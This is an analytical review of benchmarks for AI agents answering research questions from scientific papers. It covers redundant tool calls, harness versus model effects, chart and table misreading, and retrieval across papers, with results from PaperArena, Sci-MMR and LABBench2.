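Voting corrects random slips, such as misreading a bar by a point, better than it corrects a habitually bad plan, and its gains shrink as attempts are added. If an agent has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of three attempts is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. But if it has only a 30% chance and always makes the same mistake, voting lowers its accuracy to 22% with three attempts and 16% with five. So when an agent keeps taking the older method's score from paper A, its wrong answers will usually outvote its correct ones.

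### Larger step limits

In Dong and colleagues' test on EpiBench, agents succeeded more often as the limit rose to 10 steps per question, but raising it further hardly helped. Failures caused by the limit fell sharply between 5 and 10 steps and only slightly between 10 and 15, so the remaining failures had other causes.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tool calls, and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct scored 2.37, 2.45, 2.50 and 2.45 respectively. They attribute the drop from 2.50 to 2.45 to long contexts that dilute the relevant evidence. Long contexts can have this effect, but these scores are weak evidence that they did here. With about 700 questions, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the last three scores are hard to tell apart. The model also made only 2.4 calls per question under the limit of 6, so higher limits could have affected few of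 its answers.

The small model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct had the opposite problem from Gemini 2.5 Pro on PaperArena. On PaperMind's critique task, which uses questions from peer reviewers, stopping before it had enough evidence accounted for 77% of its failures. One question asked how a method based on "property signatures" improved on an earlier system called DeepCoder, other than in its results. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the paper, then looked for DeepCoder in a preprint archive and on the web. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct searched only the paper.

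### Redundant calls by model

EpiBench's minimality gap (calls relative to the minimum) ignores failed episodes. Dividing each model's total tokens by its number of solved episodes includes their cost:

| | Calls relative to the minimum | Episodes solved | Tokens per solved episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD experts | 1.01 | 80 | n/a |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 1.01 | 14 | 0.8 million |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 1.23 | 13 | 4.4 million |
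| GPT-5.2 | 1.30 | 40 | 0.6 million |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.35 | 35 | 1.1 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 15 | 2.4 million |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.32 | 25 | 1.4 million |
| GLM-4.5V | 2.60 | 3 | 5.4 million |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.07 | 10 | 4.2 million |

The two measures can give very different results. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct made few extra calls when it succeeded but used seven times as many tokens per solved episode as GPT-5.2. Token counts are also an imperfect measure, because models split text differently and some write more reasoning than others.

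Most models made proportionally more redundant calls on easy episodes than on hard ones. GPT-5-Mini's ratio of calls made to calls needed was 3.0 on easy episodes and 1.9 on hard ones. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that agents explore too much when a task is simple. The difference could also come from how the ratio is calculated, since an agent that always makes four unneeded calls would score 2.0 when four calls are enough and 1.5 when eight are. The hard episodes that an agent solves may also be the ones where little went wrong.

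### Do newer agents still waste calls?

EpiBench's prompt tells agents to avoid redundant operations and repeated searches for the same target, yet Grok-4.1 used three times the minimum number of calls. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) helps explain why such instructions have limited effect. The study gave seven agents a source that kept returning nothing useful. The agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them rarely stopped querying it for that reason.

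The agents could evaluate the results but didn't act on their evaluations. Adding a stopping rule or a price per call to the prompt helped only partly. Having the harness force an answer after the agent had judged five results in a row useless worked much better, and improved every model's success rate with the failing source. On PaperArena, a rule like this might prevent some of the extra web searches, but it wouldn't stop an agent from rechecking a correct answer, because those results don't look useless.

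Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, tested 19 mostly newer models. Each agent starts from one computer science paper and follows citations to answer a multiple-choice question, using text but no figures. It has a budget of 30 points, and reading a section costs 5, so it can read six sections at most. The models stopped in quite different ways:

- GPT-5.3 Codex often answered as soon as it had read the right papers. On two-paper questions that it and GPT-5.4 got wrong, 34–44% of the failures were premature answers.
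- Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 almost always wrote a private note before answering.
- Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and two DeepSeek models kept reading in 54–62% of cases after they had opened both of the papers they needed. Gemini 3 Flash ran out of tokens on 28% of all questions.

The models that kept reading scored between 41% and 60%, while GPT-5.3 Codex scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had no strong tendency either way, scored highest at 89%. So wasted calls are still common, but not all strong models make them.

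Extra reading is linked to lower accuracy but may not cause it. The models that over-searched were also worse at answering once they had opened the right papers, and it is reasonable for a model to keep searching when it hasn't recognised the answer. Some reading is wasteful only in hindsight, because the agent isn't told when it has found the right paper.

Several studies of small models examine unneeded tool calls more closely. *CARE-PO* (November 2026) counts a call as redundant if it could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring one. This is fairer than comparing an agent's calls with a fixed chain, because the agent can take a different route without losing credit. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model to collect only the evidence it needs. Training cut repeated evidence-gathering from 13.5% of calls to 1.0%, but choosing the wrong tool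 remained the most common kind of unneeded call in every model the paper examined.

Training may also teach agents to call tools unnecessarily. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning usually rewards models for succeeding while tools are available, so calling them can become the default. A training method that penalised tool use only where the model could have managed without it reduced calls by about 20% in 7-billion-parameter models and improved results by about 10%. Penalising every call would be riskier because it could also discourage the second search that a hard question needs.

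### Recovering from bad results

An error message is a sign that a call has failed, but a tool can also return a wrong result that looks normal. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tested 14 models by corrupting the output of a web search, a code executor and a second language model that the agent could consult. On average, agents adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search.

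The agents sometimes noticed the problem. They often made more calls when results were corrupted, and in their reasoning they sometimes questioned a result or even gave the right answer. Some apparently redundant calls may therefore be attempts to check a suspicious result, and a harness that blocked them could make agents less reliable. As with the useless sources, though, the agents often failed to act on their own judgments.

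PaperArena attributes 15% of failures to tools, but the true share could be higher. A parser that shifts a column in a table leaves no error message, so this error is harder to spot in a trace than a crash.

### The model or the harness?

Researchers can test how much of a score is due to the model by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Zhang and Liu (*Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources*, 2026) did this for a related task, extracting structured records from 23 papers on Alzheimer's disease. Each record has up to 20 scored attributes, such as the treatment, its duration and the measured outcome. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the records match those made by expert curators.

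| Harness | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver (their own) | GPT-5.4 | 81.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 58.6 |
| Copilot CLI | GPT-5.4 | 57.4 |
| Meta-Harness | GPT-5.4 | 48.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0 |

With GPT-5.4, scores spanned 33 points across harnesses, while replacing a small model with the best one tested in Claude Code added only 14.5 points. Beaver runs on top of Copilot CLI, so the 23.6-point difference between them comes from what Beaver adds. Beaver splits the work into four stages, from simple facts about the study to individual outcomes. It also provides better tools for reading tables and plots, and records where each value came from.

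Removing the stages lowered Beaver's score the most, to 60.5, compared with 66.1 without the reading tools and 70.7 without the records of evidence. For one paper, the correct output was three rows about a single outcome. Beaver produced exactly those rows, but without the stages it listed 72, covering every visit and measure. The stages are a supplied plan, like the tool chains in PaperArena's experiment, but they are the same for every paper, so they can't reveal where a particular answer is. Beaver is therefore better evidence than PaperArena that a good plan itself helps.

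The size of the effect is less certain, because Zhang and Liu improved Beaver over 34 rounds using eight of the 23 test papers. All four of their case-study papers are among those eight. One of them has 80 rows in its reference table, and since the score averages over rows, it counts for far more than a paper with three rows. On the 80-row paper, Beaver scored 0.82 and the best ordinary harness scored 0.30.

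Overfitting to the eight papers probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the version without stages went through the same number of rounds and ended only about three points above plain Copilot CLI. Reporting results on the other 15 papers separately would show how much of the gain carries over to new papers.

PaperMind makes the opposite comparison, testing seven models in one harness. On its questions that need evidence from several sources, the share of answers rated at least 4 out of 5 ranged from 1.6% for Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal when some of the models are very weak.

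The harness affects even this comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku on both PaperMind tasks without tools, but scored lower on both with them. On the multi-source questions, Sonnet averaged 2.3 tool calls in 1.04 steps, so it seldom used one result to choose the next call. Haiku averaged only slightly more steps, at 1.17, so this habit doesn't fully explain the reversal. The reversal does show that a model can be better at reading papers but worse at working in a particular loop.

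A good harness can also help an agent make fewer tool calls. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) gave a single agent a structured catalogue of each document and six tools for opening specific parts of it. The agent made a median of two calls per question, and 76% of questions took three or fewer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it scored 0.625, close to the 0.633 of an earlier three-agent system that used Claude Sonnet 4. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model much smaller than most of those in PaperArena, lowered the score only to 0.616. These questions concern one document at a time, so they need less planning than PaperArena's.

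How much the model and the harness each contribute to an agent's score depends on which models and harnesses are compared. On PaperArena, the best and worst single agents were 13.8 points apart, while adding a manager and workers changed a model's score by at most 5.4 points. The choice of model made more difference there, but both set-ups had the same eight tools and neither was built for particular kinds of question. A harness with fixed steps for comparing a result with a cited baseline might raise PaperArena scores by much more than 5 points. It would probably help less than Beaver did, because PaperArena's questions vary, while Beaver looks for the same 20 attributes in every paper.

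## Why do agents get figures, tables and calculations wrong?

Arithmetic seems to be a smaller problem for agents than getting the right values out of a paper. They often misread a figure or look at the wrong part of it, and they draw wrong conclusions from evidence they already have. Even small misreadings matter, because comparing two similar numbers magnifies them.

### From the page to the answer

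In the 62-against-58 problem, the correct answer is 6.9%, but each step between the page and the answer allows a different mistake:

| Step | Example of a mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the figure | Using the chart for another dataset, where the new method reaches 71 | 22.4% |
| Pick the series | Reading the bar for a smaller version of the method, at 60 | 3.4% |
| Read the value | Reading 61 or 63 instead of 62 | 5.2% or 8.6% |
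| Match the baseline | Using paper A's own rerun of the older method, which scored 59 | 5.1% |
| Compute | Dividing by 62 instead of 58 | 6.5% |
| Choose the unit | Reporting the difference between the two accuracies | 4 |
| Round | Rounding too early or too coarsely | 7% |

All of these answers look plausible, so the agent has no obvious reason to check them.

A misreading of one point is only 1.6% of the bar's height, but it changes the answer by a quarter. If $a$ is the new accuracy, $b$ the older one and $\delta$ the misreading, the improvement is $(a-b)/b$ and the misreading changes it by $\delta/b$. As a share of the correct answer, the error is

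$$\frac{\delta/b}{(a-b)/b} = \frac{\delta}{a-b} = \frac{\delta}{a} \cdot \frac{a}{a-b}$$

The comparison therefore multiplies the relative reading error by $a/(a-b)$, which is 15.5 here. If the older method had scored 31, the factor would be only 2. Questions about small improvements are the hardest to answer from a chart, even if the chart is easy to read. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANAGENT For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis*, also warn that errors in parsing or number extraction can lead to false statements.

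Agents can misreport improvements because "improvement" has several meanings. If a score rises from 58% to 62%, it increases by 4 percentage points, or by 6.9% relative to the older score. The error rate falls from 42% to 38%, a relative reduction of 9.5%. A paper could correctly report any of these, so an agent that copies a figure from the abstract may not give the measure the user wanted.

### Sci-MMR

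Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-MMR*, tried to separate failures to obtain evidence from failures to interpret it. Their benchmark has 235 tasks based on 170 papers in physics, computer science, biology and chemistry. Each task stays within one paper but draws on an average of nine figure panels. (The median is five, because a few tasks have very many.)

The tasks come from argument graphs, which map how a paper supports a conclusion. Evidence statements describe what a reader can see in the paper's figures and tables. These statements and background knowledge from cited works support claims, which sometimes support further claims, up to a final claim that serves as the answer. In one published example, 13 evidence statements from four figures support six intermediate claims and a final claim about an electrochemical material.

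A language model drafted the graphs and the questions. Experts then marked the region of the figure that each evidence statement was based on and rewrote the statement to include only what was visible there. They rejected 25 of the 260 tasks that reached the final review.

Eight models answered every question in four settings:

- **Captions only:** the model gets the question and the captions of the paper's figures and tables, but no images.
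- **Figures:** the model gets the question and the original figures.
- **Cropping tools:** the model can also crop and enlarge parts of the figures.
- **Written evidence:** the model gets the figures and the experts' evidence statements.

Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether each answer reached the correct conclusion. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts on 92% of 384 sampled answers.

| Model | Captions only | Figures | Cropping tools | Written evidence | Hard tasks, cropping tools |
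|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 54.9% | 60.0% | 78.3% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.5% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 76.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.1% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 46.0% | 45.5% | 50.6% | 75.3% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5V Turbo | 37.0% | 41.3% | 44.3% | 71.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 25.1% | 31.5% | 40.9% | 68.5% | 13.6% |
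| Intern-S2 | 36.6% | 26.8% | 34.0% | 60.4% | 12.3% |
| Average | 38.7% | 46.1% | 50.6% | 73.5% | 17.0% |

Giving models the figures as well as the captions raised average accuracy by only 7.4 points. Captions and general knowledge are evidently enough to answer many of the questions, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model read the figure. Intern-S2 even did better without the images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost half its accuracy.

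Cropping tools added another 4.5 points on average. With them, 260 wrong answers became right and 175 right answers became wrong, though some of these changes may be random variation between runs. On the 81 hard tasks, the tools raised the average score from 10.6% to 17.0%, but GPT-5.5 scored 29.6% (24 tasks) with or without them.

Written evidence helped far more. It raised average accuracy by 44 points on hard tasks, to 54.8%, but by only 6 points on easy ones. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the written statements both give the model the content of the figures and show which of the many panels matter. Marking the relevant regions on the figures without describing them could separate these two effects. The main problem would be finding the evidence if accuracy then rose nearly to 73.5%, or reading it if accuracy hardly rose.

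Even with the written evidence, the models failed almost half of the hard tasks, and the best model failed 31%. Better vision alone would therefore not be enough, at least on these questions.

### What the 3.1% for misreading means

Li and colleagues also sorted the 1,014 wrong answers from the figures-only setting, using fixed rules that compared each model's results on the same question across settings.

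| Label | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Failed to find the required regions | 40.1% |
| Had the evidence but misinterpreted it | 27.5% |
| Left out evidence even when given it in words | 14.0% |
| Stated the evidence and intermediate claims but gave the wrong final answer | 4.2% |
| Found the regions but misread them | 3.1% |
| Other | 11.0% |

A wrong answer got the misreading label only if the model was right with written evidence, was wrong with cropping tools, had cropped every required region, and still left more than a fifth of the evidence out of its answer. Because of these rules, the 3.1% doesn't show that models almost always read a value correctly once they have found it.

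Models rarely met the cropping condition. Among runs that used the cropping tool, 62.1% found at least one required region, but only 12.7% found all of them. If a model cropped eight of nine required regions correctly and misread one of those eight, the rules would usually count the error as a failure to find the regions.

The test for a correct crop is also strict. The overlap between the crop and the expert's box must be at least half of the total area they cover together. If the box surrounds a single bar and the model crops the whole panel to include the axis, the crop could fail, even though that's the sensible way to read a bar. In one published case, the model answered correctly from crops that contained the relevant structure, but none of them counted as a match.

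The share of misreadings rose from 3.1% to 5.5% when Li and colleagues loosened the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.3, and fell to 1.9% when they tightened it to 0.7. The true share is therefore probably well above 3.1%, although some of the 31 answers behind that number may not be misreadings, since a model can read a value correctly and leave it out of its answer. The combined share of 43.2% for failing to find or read evidence in the figures is more reliable than either part.

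The misinterpretation label is also broad. More than half of the questions have no intermediate claims, and for those the rules count any wrong answer that states at least 80% of the evidence as a misinterpretation. The broader finding has other support, since 37% of all answers from figures alone that stated at least 80% of the evidence were wrong.

Sci-MMR grades models' conclusions, so it doesn't measure how precisely they read numbers. A model that reads 61 instead of 62 can still correctly conclude that the new method is better. In PaperArena, the same misreading could make the answer wrong.

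### Is numerical reasoning the weak point?

On CharXiv, the 2024 chart benchmark, GPT-4o did much worse on questions that required reasoning than on descriptive ones. But many of the reasoning questions also required estimating values from the chart, so they tested chart reading too. The gap is therefore not clear evidence for the common explanation that models get numbers wrong because they reason badly about quantities.

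A better test is to give agents clean data and see how often they still get numbers wrong. In *PAPERANCHOR*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise research papers using the raw results in each project's files. The agents added or changed 1,192 numbers across the 40 drafts. Two models independently checked a random sample of 300 against the data, and both judged the same 13 (about 4%) to be wrong.

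That share includes numbers that weren't factual claims. Of the 206 that both models marked as either correct or wrong, 6% were wrong. People then recomputed 122 numbers from the sample, including every one that looked suspicious. They found 16 errors, including ten of the original 13 and six new ones, two of which both models had accepted.

Here are some of the errors the agents made:

| Mistake | Number in the paper | Correct number |
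|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 15.1 | 15.04 |
| Reporting 48 episodes out of 200 as percentage points | 48 points | 24 points |
| Using the wrong total | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Using a different set of runs | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Counting two variants as separate series | 14 | 12 |

Apart from the rounding error, these mistakes came from choosing the wrong thing to count or compare. The agents could use code for the arithmetic, but they still had to decide which quantity the sentence needed. Dividing by 62 instead of 58 is the same kind of mistake.

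The 4% error rate isn't directly comparable with those on PaperArena, because the agents in this study chose their own analyses, didn't have to read values from images, and used much newer models. The rate is also per number, and each draft has about 30 new numbers, so it implies an average of more than one error per paper. Still, it suggests that calculation is fairly reliable when the inputs are in a file.

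Nguyen and Bagci also tested a way to catch such errors. For each number, the agent writes a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data, and another program reruns the code and compares the results. When Sonnet 5.5 could choose whether to run this check, it left an average of 2.96 planted errors per paper, compared with 3.08 without the check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, no planted errors remained.

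A harness for answering research questions could include a similar check, which would catch an agent that computed 6.9% and then wrote 6.8%. It wouldn't catch a misread bar, because the code would use the wrong value. It would also miss code that correctly computes the wrong quantity, which caused both errors the original check missed in the human-checked sample. Running more code would not be enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already ran code far more often than PaperArena's questions required.

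### Vision compared with arithmetic

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared visual and symbolic tasks more directly. They tested 18 recent models, without tools, on 544 questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

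In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was only off by one or had only a single wrong element. Errors of this kind matter in the 62-against-58 problem.

More reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on symbolic ones. On the main measure, a model got credit for a question only if it answered all four versions correctly on four tries each. With more reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Averaged over all 18 models, the gain was about 20 points for arithmetic and 5 for charts, although there were only three sets of arithmetic questions and seven sets of chart questions. A model that has misread a chart can reason for longer and still use the wrong value.

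The 73% figure doesn't generalize to scientific papers. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the questions had images, many of them AI-generated. A model also classified the causes of the errors, although a second model attributed nearly the same share to vision (72%).

Newer models have made clear progress. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 90.2% on the visual tasks by the same strict measure, fairly close to its 98.3% on the mathematical ones. On a single try, it answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.5, the best model on Sci-MMR. That comparison exaggerates the progress somewhat, because GPT-5.5's failures helped guide the choice of questions. But current agents probably read figures better than the ones Sci-MMR tested.

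Models may also be weak at searching an image repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved nine of them (10.6%), while people averaged 96.1%. The puzzles aren't charts, but a question about nine figure panels also requires looking back and forth between details. The result is consistent with Sci-MMR's finding that models usually find some of the evidence but rarely all of it.

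### How accurately do models read charts?

Chart-reading accuracy depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *PlotPick*, Carstensen (2026) asked nine models that accept images to turn charts into tables, and scored the results with numeric F1. Like SIN-Bench's relevance score, numeric F1 combines the share of extracted numbers that are correct with the share of true numbers that the model found. An extracted number counts as correct if it is within 5% of a true value that no other number has already matched.

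Suppose a chart shows 62, 58, 40 and 71, and a model reads 63, 58, 44 and 71. The 63 is close enough to count as correct, but the 44 is 10% too high and doesn't count. Three of the four extracted numbers are correct, and the model found three of the four true ones, so the score is 75%.

A 5% tolerance is generous for questions like PaperArena's. It accepts any reading of the 62 bar from 58.9 to 65.1, so the calculated improvement could be anywhere from 1.6% to 12.2%. Even a 1% tolerance allows answers from 5.8% to 8.0%.

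The score also doesn't depend on labels. If a chart showed both methods and the model swapped their values, giving 58 to the new one and 62 to the older one, it would still score 100%. The calculated improvement would then be −6.5%, so the better method would look worse.

The table gives scores on two sets of computer-drawn charts, at two tolerances. DePlot is a small model trained specifically to turn charts into tables.

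| Model | ChartX, within 5% | ChartX, within 1% | PlotQA, within 5% | PlotQA, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.1% | 93.4% | 83.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.4% | 90.8% | 74.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 89.0% | 85.2% | 56.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 81.9% | 70.2% | 40.4% |
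| DePlot | 74.3% | 68.2% | 87.0% | 82.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's score on PlotQA drops by 30 points at the tighter tolerance, so many of its readings were close but not exact. The two chart sets are scored slightly differently. PlotQA's scoring is more lenient because it grades only the row or column that best matches the one series with known values, so stricter scoring does not explain the lower PlotQA scores.

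Some ChartX charts have the values printed next to the bars or points, which turns the task into reading text. Every model scored higher on these charts than on similar ones without printed values, by 0.7 to 18.5 points. The two groups of charts also differed in other ways, so the printed values may not explain the whole difference. PlotQA's charts apparently have no printed values.

Carstensen also gives an example from medicine. Two groups of patients have average scores of 20 and 22, with a standard deviation of 5, so the standardised difference between them is 0.40. If someone misreads both averages by 5% in opposite directions, the result is either −0.02 or 0.82. A moderate effect could disappear or double, even though both readings would count as correct under the metric.

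Software that scores chart reading can also pick the wrong series. In the first version of the PlotPick study, the scoring program checked the models' answers against the years on the axis instead of the bar lengths for 427 charts. The corrected version withdrew the claim that every model had beaten DePlot on both sets of charts.

None of these scores come from real papers. Carstensen does not claim that the results carry over to published figures, which can have overlapping lines, unusual axes and many panels.

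### How tables break

Tables print their values, so an agent doesn't have to estimate them. The difficulty is keeping each number attached to the right row and column. Suppose the table in paper B has these two rows of headers:

| | Dataset X | | Dataset Y | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy | F1 |
| Older method | 58 | 55 | 64 | 61 |

A parser can copy every number correctly and still misread the headers "Dataset X" and "Dataset Y", which are merged cells that each cover two columns. If the parser drops the top row, the agent sees two columns called "Accuracy" and can't tell which one it needs. If it chooses 64 instead of 58, it calculates an improvement of −3.1%. If the parser keeps the top row but treats each merged cell as a single column, "Dataset Y" ends up above the F1-score for dataset X, and 55 looks like a result for the wrong dataset.

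Merged cells are common in the tables of scientific papers. *Beyond String Matching* (2026) collected 41,090 tables from papers posted in December 2025. A language model classified 64.0% of them as regular grids, 24.2% as having a few merged cells, and 11.7% as having more complicated merging or nested tables.

Parsers differ in how well they handle such tables. *CLEAR* (2026) tested MinerU, the parser used in PaperArena, on 30 tables, 24 of which were hard cases with many merged cells, deep headers or large grids. MinerU got one of the 30 wrong. With so few tables, the true error rate on similar ones could be from about 1% to 17%. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that reads tables as images, did worse because it merged or split cells incorrectly. Showing the agent a picture of the table therefore avoids the parser's mistakes but can introduce similar ones.

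Other tools fail on simpler cases. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a table that the software misread in PDF form because its first header row had merged cells. The software's PDF reader also can't extract captions or footnotes. If a footnote explains that one score comes from a smaller test set, an agent that doesn't see the footnote can't tell that comparing that score with the others is unfair.

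Finding a table and reading it are separate problems, as with figures. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) improved how GROBID, a widely used parser for scientific papers, detects where tables begin and end. Afterwards, detection was no longer the main limit, but GROBID still made more mistakes in cell contents than the best competing tool. Its component for reading cells was trained on only 75 tables.

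A parser's overall score may not show how often its errors matter. *ParseBench-2* (2026) grades parsing errors by severity and treats changes such as dashes in empty cells or bold row labels as harmless. For an agent comparing results, a value under the wrong header is much worse than any number of these harmless changes.

### Models that can't see the figure

PaperArena's text-only agents work from GPT-4o's descriptions of the figures. Wang and colleagues found that two of these agents, both Qwen3 models, were noticeably less accurate on questions about figures, and they attribute the drop to the agents' reliance on the descriptions.

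An accurate description can still leave out what the question needs. If GPT-4o writes that the new method "slightly outperforms" the others, the agent can't recover the bar's value of 62. If GPT-4o misreports the value as 61, the agent can't check it against the bar. Calling the figure analyzer again won't help if the second description contains the same error.

In Sci-MMR's test with captions alone, GPT-5.5 scored 18 points lower than it did with images, while Kimi K2.7 scored only two points lower. This is a rough guide to the loss in PaperArena, which may be smaller because a good description contains more than a caption. One could measure that loss by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can process images, only GPT-4o's descriptions and comparing its score with the one it gets when it sees the figures.

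## Why is evidence spread across several papers hard to use?

To use evidence from several papers, an agent has to find each paper, find the right place in it, retain what it found, and combine results obtained under matching experimental conditions. In the example with accuracies of 62 and 58, the agent has to identify paper B, find the right cell in its table, retain the 62 from paper A, and check that both accuracies come from comparable tests.

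Weaker agents often fail because they never open the right paper. Stronger agents find most papers whose answers are in the text, but they lose many points when the answer is in a figure or a supplementary file, and more when they have to combine the evidence.

### The same question with less and less help

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, designed biology questions that separate finding a paper from finding the right place in it. Contractors who had a PhD in biology or a related field, or were working towards one, wrote 101 questions about figures (FigQA2) and 100 about tables (TableQA2). Each question comes in three versions:

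- **Image:** the model gets the figure or table as an image.
- **PDF:** the model gets the whole paper and has to find the figure or table in it.
- **Retrieval:** the model gets only the question and has to find the paper too.

The question writers had to make sure that the answer appeared only in the figure or table and not in the paper's text. They also had to put enough detail in the retrieval questions to identify the paper. The answers are free text, whereas an earlier version of the benchmark, LAB-Bench, used multiple choice. LAB-Bench also always supplied the image, so it tested only the ability to read the figure or table.

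The Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, run by the company behind the benchmark, lists these best scores:

| Version | Figures | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| PDF | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Retrieval | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 has the highest score in all three figure versions. It answered 67 of 101 questions correctly when given the figure, 65 when it had to find the figure in a PDF, and 43 when it also had to find the paper. The number of correct answers fell by 2 with the first added step and by 22 with the second.

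The loss of two questions from putting the figure in a PDF is too small to mean anything, because repeating the test changed the score by more. The *LABBench2* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, reports a June 2026 re-run of GPT-5.2. Given the images but no tools, the model answered 53 questions correctly, compared with 57 in the original paper. The loss of 22 questions is much harder to explain by chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 35 percentage points, if the two runs are treated as independent.

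On Sci-MMR, models often failed to find the regions they needed, unlike in the first of these results. A Sci-MMR task draws on nine figure panels on average, while a FigQA2 question concerns one figure, and finding one figure in a paper is evidently much easier than finding every relevant panel.

The best table scores with the image, the PDF and retrieval come from three different models, so the differences between them only put bounds on how much any single model lost. No model scored above 88.0% with the PDF, so Claude Opus 4.5 lost at least 7 points between the image and the PDF, and GPT-5.2 Pro lost at most 18 points between the PDF and retrieval.

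The leaderboard's 66.3% for figure images presumably comes from the set-up that combines tools with high reasoning effort. Without tools, GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% in the original paper. The ten extra correct answers could be due to either the tools or the reasoning effort.

### Finding a paper or getting at its figure

GPT-5.2 answers 22 fewer questions correctly in the retrieval version, but the difficulty of searching for papers may not explain the whole drop. The agent must also get access to the paper and obtain the figure in a form it can look at. A web search that returns only text can identify the right paper without providing the chart.

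Other parts of LABBench2 help to separate these problems, because they also require the agent to find the source:

| Where the answer is | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial record | 120 | 93.3% |
| Patent | 121 | 90.9% |
| Research paper's full text | 168 | 85.1% |
| Table in a paper | 100 | 70.0% |
| Figure in a paper | 101 | 42.6% |
| Supplementary file | 125 | 36.8% |

GPT-5.2 Pro has the best score in every row except figures, where GPT-5.2 leads. The models' scores fall when the answer is outside the running text. If they were generally bad at finding documents, they would also do badly in the first three rows.

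In the original paper, GPT-5.2 with tools answered 81.5% of the full-text questions correctly, so it probably found the right paper at least about that often. If it found papers equally often for the figure questions and read the figures as well as it does from a supplied PDF, it would score about $0.815 \times 0.644 = 52\%$. It scored 42.6%. The 10-point gap could come from figures that the agent couldn't open, or from questions with weaker clues about which paper to find. With only 101 questions, some of the gap could also be chance.

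Laurent and colleagues similarly write that models with web search retrieve papers more reliably, but that extracting information from those papers remains a significant bottleneck. They suspect that the variety of formats in supplementary files, which include PDFs, spreadsheets and separate images, makes information in those files harder to extract.

Models showed the same pattern on the benchmark's questions about DNA and protein sequences. They did about equally well whether the sequence was in the prompt or in an attached file, but very badly when they had to fetch it from a source themselves. Even with tools, the best model answered only 45.3% of the questions that needed a specific database record. In these questions, several entries can have similar names, and the agent has to understand how the database is organised.

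A fourth version of the figure questions that gave the agent the paper's title but not the PDF would resolve much of this uncertainty. If scores rose to nearly 64%, the problem would be identifying the paper, and if they stayed near 43%, it would be obtaining the paper and its figures.

### What a second paper adds

Every figure and table question in LABBench2 needs only one paper. When a question needs two, the agent has to succeed with both, so its overall chance of success is its chance with the first paper multiplied by its chance with the second.

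The 62-against-58 problem needs a chart from a supplied paper and a table from a paper that the agent has to find. Using the best LABBench2 score for each part, the chance of getting both values right would be:

| What the agent receives | Chart in paper A | Table in paper B | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the chart and table | 66.3% | 95.0% | 63% |
| Both PDFs | 64.4% | 88.0% | 57% |
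| Paper A only | 64.4% | 70.0% | 45% |

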